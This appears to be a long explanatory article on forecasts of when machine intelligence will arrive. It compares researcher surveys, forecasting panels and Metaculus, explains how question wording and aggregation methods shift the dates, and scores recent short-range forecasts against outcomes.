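# Forecasts of machine intelligence by 2045: why they are uncertain, which milestones would narrow them, and how to deploy autonomous systems in stages

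## What it means to forecast machine intelligence by 2045

A forecast of machine intelligence is an estimate of when machines will be able to do the work that people now do. Among researchers, professional forecasters, modellers and popular writers, some put this in 2027 and others after 2100. The year 2045 is prominent in the debate because the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose it in 2005 as the date of "the singularity", and because several later surveys of AI researchers produced dates close to it.

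A careful forecast is a probability distribution over dates. For each year, it gives the chance that the event will have happened by then. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The median is the year by which the forecast reaches 50%, here 2047. Half of the probability lies later, some of it much later, which a headline that experts "expect" such machines in 2047 leaves out. An interval shows some of this spread. The span from the 10% date to the 90% date is an 80% interval, and a forecaster who gives one thinks there is an 80% chance that the true date falls inside it.

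Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution (a flexible curve often used for waiting times) to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the curves into one. The width of the resulting curve therefore reflects both each researcher's own uncertainty and the disagreement between researchers. The thin 95% confidence band plotted around the average shows only how precisely the survey estimates average opinion, though it is easy to misread as a range of likely dates. The band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, even though respondents were no closer to agreement.

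How far to trust a forecaster's probabilities depends on how well calibrated she is. She is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, because a single outcome is weak evidence. A forecast that gives machines a 10% chance of outdoing people at everything by the end of 2027 also gives a 90% chance that they won't, so it would be barely tested if they didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The arrival of machines that outdo people at everything will happen once or not at all, so any track record has to come from smaller questions whose answers are already known.

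### The events that people forecast

The 2047 median is for *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could arrive while most people still had jobs. They also told respondents to exclude work for which being human is the qualification, such as jury service, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

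*Full automation of labour*, or FAOL, is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's definition doesn't, since respondents were again told to ignore adoption. HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event by definition, yet the respondents' median forecast for FAOL was 2116.

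*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, has no agreed definition. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has a more exact definition, written for the institute's expert panel. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

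Some forecasters now predict when AI development will be automated, rather than when all work will be. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of increasingly advanced milestones. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company with a SAR would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is more advanced still and could automate all white-collar work.

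A system can reach one of these points and miss another, most clearly when only one of them requires physical work. A program that outperformed every lawyer, analyst and engineer at desk work could pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test without being able to fold laundry. It would fail the test for HLMI, which covers every task. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about both folding laundry and wiring a house. Cotra sets the most demanding physical requirement. She proposes to forecast a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could go on making copies of themselves if every human died. They would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz and manufacture chips.

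The definitions also differ on cost. A system that did all desk work at three times the price of a human would count as AGI for the institute's panel but not as HLMI. The definitions can't be ranked neatly from easy to hard either. The forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics in its AGI question, which makes it harder to satisfy than a test of remote work, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the question does not cover long projects or new scientific insight. A machine could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

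### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil had a different event in mind. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel to the 2005 book, describes the singularity as a merger in which people connect their brains to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud and extend their intelligence millions of times over. He expects this around 2045. He expects machines to match people much earlier. Since 1999 he has predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass a demanding Turing test, conversing by text so well that nobody can tell it from a human. In an interview with the radio programme Science Friday he kept to both dates, though he thought a computer would probably pass the test sooner.

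The 2045 date rests on an extrapolation of computing power. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the steps from the 2005 book:

- In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world will by then spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
- All living human brains together run at about 10²⁶ computations per second, so at that point one year's output of hardware equals humanity's whole biological capacity.
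- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will itself buy 10²⁶, and a year's output will be a billion times that capacity.

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 rather than the early 2030s because he thought the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough at the earlier date. AI Impacts finds no clear reason why the singularity should come when machines have a billion times human capacity rather than when they match it. It also notes that Kurzweil does not show that software will keep pace with hardware.

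The growth rate is another difficulty. Computing per dollar would have to double roughly every five months to rise from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, which takes about thirty doublings. According to the 2024 book, it actually doubles about every sixteen months. At that pace, thirty doublings take forty years, and the billionfold mark would be reached in the 2070s.

Survey medians near 2045 do not confirm Kurzweil's argument, because the respondents were answering a different question, but they do make 2045 a useful year to ask about. The 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for HLMI. The next survey in the series, which researchers answered in December 2024, gave 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. On those figures, HLMI by 2045 has close to an even chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel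 has a median of 2050 for its version of AGI, but only on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance that the median implies gives roughly 40% by 2050, and less by 2045.

### A worked example

A simple curve can illustrate how much a shift of a few years in the median matters. The two HLMI figures from the 2023 survey, 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, correspond to waits of 4 and 24 years from 2023. We assume that the waiting time is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. Grace and colleagues used averaged gamma curves instead.

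On a bell curve the 10% point lies 1.28 standard deviations below the middle. The logarithms of the 10% point, 4 years, and the median, 24 years, differ by ln 6, or 1.79, so one standard deviation is 1.79 / 1.28 = 1.40. The year 2045, a wait of 22 years, lies (ln 24 − ln 22) / 1.40 = 0.06 standard deviations below the middle, which corresponds to a probability of 47.5%. The curve is symmetrical in logarithms and the 10% point is a sixth of the median wait, so the 90% point is six times the median wait, which is 144 years, or 2167.

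The table adds two variations. One moves the median to 2042 and keeps the same spread. The other keeps the two survey points but replaces the lognormal with a Weibull curve, another standard shape for waiting times.

| Assumed curve | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Chance by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, median 2047 | 2027 | 2047 | 2167 | 47.5% |
| Lognormal, median 2042 | 2026 | 2042 | 2137 | 54% |
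| Weibull, median 2047 | 2027 | 2047 | 2098 | 47% |

Moving the median forecast five years earlier changes the chance of machine intelligence by 2045 by less than seven percentage points. The choice of curve barely affects that chance, because 2045 is close to a point the survey supplied, but it moves the 90% date by almost seventy years. Neither of the survey's two figures gives any information about the late tail, so a precise date there mostly reflects the modeller's choice of curve.

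The passing of time is also evidence. If 2026 ends without HLMI and nobody has learned anything else, the first curve's probability of HLMI by 2045 falls from 47.5% to about 44%, because the curve had given some probability to HLMI arriving by the end of 2026.

### Why the range is so wide

The forecasts differ because of four uncertainties: what counts as the arrival of machine intelligence, whether current trends will continue, whether AI will speed up its own development, and what people will choose to do.

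The choice of definition can matter more than everything in the table above. The same lognormal calculation, applied to the FAOL answers from the 2023 survey (10% by 2037, 50% by 2116), gives a chance of about 16% by 2045, a third of the HLMI figure. In an online poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI is already here, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The poll is small and deserves little weight as a measure of opinion, but no choice of median could reconcile those respondents with someone whose definition requires robots that can do an electrician's work. Better definitions would not settle every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the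 same organisations and with the same data, still come to very different conclusions.

Almost every near-term forecast extends a trend. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, they project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at minimally sufficient quality. The projection depends mainly on that condition, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it already fails for the best-known trend, the length of task that a model can complete. He compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that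 real tasks are messier and progress on them is slower.

Progress could also accelerate through feedback, if AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters (generalists with strong records) gave this 8%. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier laboratories. At the fast end of the range, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026 that a SAR would probably arrive during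 2027. The whole sequence of events would happen within the next few years if feedback is strong, but over decades if it is weak. A median in the 2040s may therefore be an average of two groups of forecasters, and few people in either group may think the 2040s especially likely.

Human choices enter the forecasts mostly as assumptions. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that science continues undisturbed. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but in the same article they urge companies to pause. If the companies did, the forecast would have helped prevent the event it predicted. If there is no SAR at the end of 2027, anyone judging the forecast will therefore have to check whether the companies slowed down. Choices about use also matter when the forecast event depends on use, as Cotra's does. People might keep running power stations long after machines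 could take over, although she doubts that the AI industry would hold back for more than a couple of years.

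## What surveys and forecasting panels predict, and how wording changes the answer

The near-even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2045 comes from surveys of researchers, which teams have run for more than a decade. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported on a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

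AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest series of surveys since then. It has conducted four surveys of researchers who published at leading AI venues, keeping almost all the questions the same. Grace and colleagues report the results up to 2023, and Portfolio reports those of the latest survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 50% by | FAOL, 50% by | Gap in years |
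|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. Portfolio gives the medians without the 10% and 90% dates, so readers can't tell whether the range narrowed as the median moved.

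The HLMI median moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts widened the survey from two venues to six in 2023, but authors from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the new venues don't explain the change. Forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry, became only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them became later. The big shift in the HLMI date therefore looks more like a change in general outlook than the result of revised forecasts for particular tasks.

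### Asking for a date or for a probability

AI Impacts asks every question about timing in two ways and randomly assigns half of the researchers it surveys to each version. One half receives three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gives the number of years until the event becomes that likely. The other half receives three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gives the chance that the event will happen within each. If the researchers already had a forecast in mind, both versions would produce roughly the same curve.

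In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast of respondents who named dates reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2040, while that of respondents who gave probabilities reached it in 2057. Only the first group's forecast therefore makes HLMI more likely than not by 2045.

The same pattern is visible in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, set out before fitting any curves. These are the median answers from 2023:

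| Event | Years until 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within the longest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 / 20 / 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 40 / 70 / 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

For high-level machine intelligence, people asked for probabilities placed both the 10% and the 50% point twice as far away as people asked for dates. One possible reason is that naming the year when the chance reaches 90% requires assuming that the event will almost certainly happen eventually. Someone asked for the probability within ten years can answer 0%, as at least half of that group did for full automation of labor. The answers differed in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, and AI Impacts combines the two.

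In the raw answers from 2023, the median respondent who named dates put the 50% point in 2043 and the 90% point in 2073, almost exactly the dates that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a decade earlier. The comparison is rough because the two surveys sampled different groups, so the match may be partly luck. The AI Impacts medians near 2060 in the table above include the later dates implied by the answers of people who gave probabilities, so they aren't evidence that researchers became more cautious after 2013 and then changed their minds.

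### The gap between tasks and occupations

Forecasts depend much more on the wording of the event than on the form of the answer. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task (HLMI) could also do every occupation (FAOL). FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but in 2023 the respondents' median forecast for FAOL was 69 years later.

Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, so no respondent need have contradicted themselves. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from putting one question to optimists and the other to sceptics. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that the combined picture is strange, because machines would become better than people at everything and people would then leave that ability unused for several generations.

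Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they mention two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated.

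The assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the average chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. Suppose disruption were the only reason the two groups' answers differed, and that any disruption would stop automation completely. Since 12.3 is only 35% of 34.7, the FAOL group would have to put the chance of a major disruption to science within 20 years at about 65%, and the same calculation for the ten-year answers gives 67%. It is hard to believe that AI researchers think a major disruption is that likely.

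The earlier questions are a more plausible explanation. Someone who has just tried to think of the job that will be hardest for machines has a difficult case in mind when the FAOL question arrives, while someone who reads "every task" in the HLMI question may think of ordinary tasks and forget the difficult ones. If so, the HLMI date could be too early because people overlooked hard cases, or the FAOL date could be too late because one vivid case dominated the answer, but we can't determine which from the survey.

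Respondents may also have found it hard to keep adoption out of their answers. Both questions included an instruction to consider only feasibility, but the word "occupation", unlike "task", brings to mind licences, employers and customers. As noted earlier, Sarma and colleagues, who are specialists reviewing the literature, describe FAOL as requiring deployment, contrary to its definition. Researchers spending fifteen minutes on a questionnaire could misread it in the same way.

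AI Impacts could separate these explanations by randomising the extra features. For example, it could ask some respondents to name the hardest task before they date HLMI, and omit the four occupations for some of those who date FAOL. Until someone does this, there is little reason to treat 2047, rather than 2116, as researchers' real view. Adamczewski found that the HLMI result has received far more coverage than the FAOL one, so readers mostly see the earlier date. The gap between the two dates had narrowed to 56 years by December 2024, which is still more than four times the thirteen-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023.

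### Combining thousands of answers into one curve

The published medians also depend on how the analysts combine the answers. Grace and colleagues take the mean probability across the respondents' gamma curves for each future year.

Adamczewski criticises the use of gamma curves because each has only two adjustable parameters and usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. The fitting method also tends to match two points closely and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance that the event would happen within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in five thousand. Such errors are serious for individual forecasts, but the combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski used flexible curves that match every answer exactly.

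The choice between mean and median has a larger effect. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by some early year at 2%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. For a much later year they might say 10%, 90% and 99%, which gives a mean of 66% and a median of 90%. The mean gives more weight to outlying answers, so it produces a flatter curve, with more probability on very early and very late dates.

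This is why the FAOL curve has such a long tail. If a fifth of respondents think full automation has almost no chance even after several centuries, the mean probability can't rise much above 80%, however certain everyone else is. Adamczewski's rerun of the original method puts the 80% date for FAOL in 2843, a year that few respondents, if any, can have had in mind.

He also considers the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasting specialists recommend because it gives more weight to confident forecasts. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%, while the ordinary mean gives 5.5%. If the first forecast is 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls to 1.0%. But the method fails on the survey data because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single answer of 0% forces the result to zero.

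Adamczewski's own version takes the median and pools the answers about tasks and occupations:

| Method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled forecast reaches 80% earlier than either original curve. Pooling alone can't cause that, so the difference comes from replacing the mean with the median. Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that this replacement is an improvement. He has moderate confidence in pooling, which at least stops people from quoting whichever question suits them. But if respondents misunderstood one of the questions, that misunderstanding also affects the pooled date of 2073.

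He is most confident about showing how far apart the respondents are, a change that alters none of the numbers. In the pooled answers, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. On the FAOL question alone, the probabilities from the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so a median that falls between the clusters represents a view that hardly any respondents hold.

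AI Impacts has not contested any of this. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it says the report introduces several improvements and recommends it to readers. Adamczewski writes that the group plans to use his code for future surveys. Grace and colleagues had already warned that if small changes in wording change the answers a lot, even the combined answer to any one question is not an accurate guide.

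### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Grace replies in *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that AI Impacts paid people to respond, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She adds that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get a response rate of around 10%.

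This reply mostly concerns the survey's questions about human extinction, but its comparison of groups is the most useful check on the dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than the rest, but were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond, so correcting for this would make the median slightly earlier.

According to Portfolio, the people who ran the December 2024 survey think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at such companies were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics were, so including more of them would probably bring the dates forward again. The earlier dates would not necessarily be more accurate, because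 although these researchers see unpublished results, people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take a job building it.

Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Grace and colleagues cite this as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. It also means that the 2047 median mostly reflects quick answers to a question outside respondents' daily work, which may be why wording affects the answers so much.

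### Panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes people who forecast more deliberately. It surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month, and can track whether individual members change their minds. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it does. The definition of AGI, described earlier, requires a system to beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work. A footnote on the same page instead requires *top* human performance on the vast majority of such work, so secondary accounts may disagree about what the panel was forecasting.

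The experts and superforecasters both put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives before then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The experts' median is later after including the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. A 50% overall chance then corresponds to a 62.5% chance conditional on AGI arriving this century (0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625). A straight line between the experts' dates of 2050 and 2065 reaches that level in about 2057. The same method gives a conditional chance of about 39% by 2045, or about 31% overall. These estimates are approximate because they combine the medians of separate questions. The 31% is still well below the near-even chance from the AI Impacts surveys, even though LEAP's AGI does not have to do any physical work.

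Superforecasters have not always given the earlier dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. The tournament used a different definition, so the fall to 2047 does not show exactly how much opinion changed. A better measure comes from 264 members of LEAP who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. Despite nine months of rapid progress, the average rose only modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

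The forecasts on Metaculus are much earlier. Grace and colleagues give its median as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters. If these figures refer to the same question, the median fell by eight years and then rose by about one. The AI Impacts medians for HLMI have only moved earlier since 2016, but this doesn't conflict with the Metaculus figures, because the latest AI Impacts answers are from December 2024 and both series were moving in the same direction until about then. Metaculus forecasters are volunteers who choose to answer the question, not a sample from a defined population.

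More recent polls of researchers exist, but they were conducted less carefully. In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. Playtech reports that another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years. In the same poll, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% said that AGI already exists or will within five years, at least 19 people must have given both answers. Some of them may expect the breakthrough very soon. Others may have answered each question without considering the other, much as the AI Impacts respondents seem to have done with tasks and occupations.

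*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result concerns policy preferences rather than when AGI will arrive, but it is relevant to the HLMI medians, which assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. A deliberate halt could break that assumption.

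### How much the medians can tell us

Averaging many guesses can give an accurate answer even when most of them are poor, if people's errors are independent, because the high guesses then offset the low ones. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility in defence of combined forecasts. However, the framing effects are errors that many respondents share. Sending the same questionnaire to another 20,000 researchers would measure the 17-year difference between the two versions of the HLMI question more precisely but would not remove it.

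The surveys are much better evidence of how much informed people disagree. Among those who named dates in 2023, the middle 70% put a 50% chance of HLMI anywhere from 7 to 50 years away (2030 to 2073). Among those who gave probabilities, the middle 70% ranged from a 4% to a 75% chance within 20 years. LEAP's members disagree about narrower questions too. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. This evidence contradicts claims that experts agree on AGI within a few years or that they dismiss the idea.

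Grace defends the surveys by arguing that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate AI now or later is already betting on how quickly it will advance, and she says the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. That is a good reason to consult researchers, though she also says their forecasts are rough estimates rather than reliable predictions.

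Researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus users could all agree on 2045 and be wrong for the same reason, because they read the same news and often one another's forecasts. Their accuracy can be tested only on shorter-range forecasts whose dates have passed.

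## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

The first forecasts of machine intelligence were much too optimistic. In 1955 four researchers proposed the workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten scientists could make a significant advance on at least one of the field's central problems in a summer. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who attended the workshop in 1956, predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. That capability is close to the surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which researchers in December 2024 still placed about 18 years away.

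Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied this history more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Their best-known result, that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, was a mistake. Katja Grace traced it in 2016 to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Journalists have also turned the result into a claim that experts are no more accurate than the public, as in Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*. Even without the mistake, the data couldn't have shown who was more accurate, because many of the predicted dates were still in the future.

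The failed early forecasts are good evidence that eminent researchers can be badly wrong about AI. They are weaker evidence that researchers always err towards optimism, because people remember and quote the boldest predictions.

### How far ahead people can forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. He later wrote that their accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Some slow-moving subjects are easier to forecast. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders.

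Most subjects have few long-range forecasts that can be scored. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that the historical record was too thin to show how accurately people forecast ten or more years ahead. Many old forecasts were too vague to score, and most came without probabilities.

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which reports on their 2022 tournament, notes that there is limited evidence that their skill extends to technical fields or distant dates. Some of their long-range answers were also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance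 by 2100. The second number should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Small differences between their long-range probabilities therefore mean very little.

### Recent forecasts, question by question

Short-range forecasts are easier to check, and several from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, can now be compared with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He is a member of LEAP and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he was partly assessing his own forecasts.

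Two of his questions concern benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. The 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Annualised revenue is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

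| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026; 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, best score | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | LEAP experts / superforecasters / public | 3.4 / 3.5 / 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
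| Annualised revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were too low, and most of the panel's were even lower. He explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

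The Forecasting Research Institute began asking for time-horizon forecasts on 20 April 2026, when the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR, an organisation that tests AI models, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos to its results. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, puts its horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeds the public's forecast for the end of the year, but not the experts' or the superforecasters', which will prove too low only if a later model exceeds them. Todd, who forecast six hours, thinks he is on track.

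The experts expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. But when the institute asked the same panel directly about eight-hour tasks, the median year was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The experts may expect progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they may have answered the two questions without connecting them. The date when the horizon reaches eight hours should help show whether they are still too cautious.

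Scoring these forecasts before the end of 2026 makes forecasters look more prone to underestimating progress than they may prove to be. A record score can only rise, so a forecast of 32% is proved too low as soon as a model scores 33%, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. For example, Todd expected frontier AI companies to have $225bn in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. He suspects that this was too high, but in October it couldn't yet be marked wrong.

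### The mathematics forecasts

The largest apparent error concerns mathematics. In its December 2024 survey (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*), AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

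Mathematicians have not yet validated that proof, and Todd says doing so could take several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, will consider a solution only after it has been published and mathematicians have had at least two more years to accept it.

OpenAI has since released much more work for them to check. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Todd says the release solved hundreds of important open problems, but nobody has yet established that it did.

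If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, the event happened about 28 years before the survey's median date. If it fails, whether the event has happened depends on how famous a problem must be to count as one "such as" a Millennium problem. The respondents may still have given the early date some probability. But Todd, who was more optimistic than most about AI, gave only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having original ideas. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

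### Forecasts that were too fast or about right

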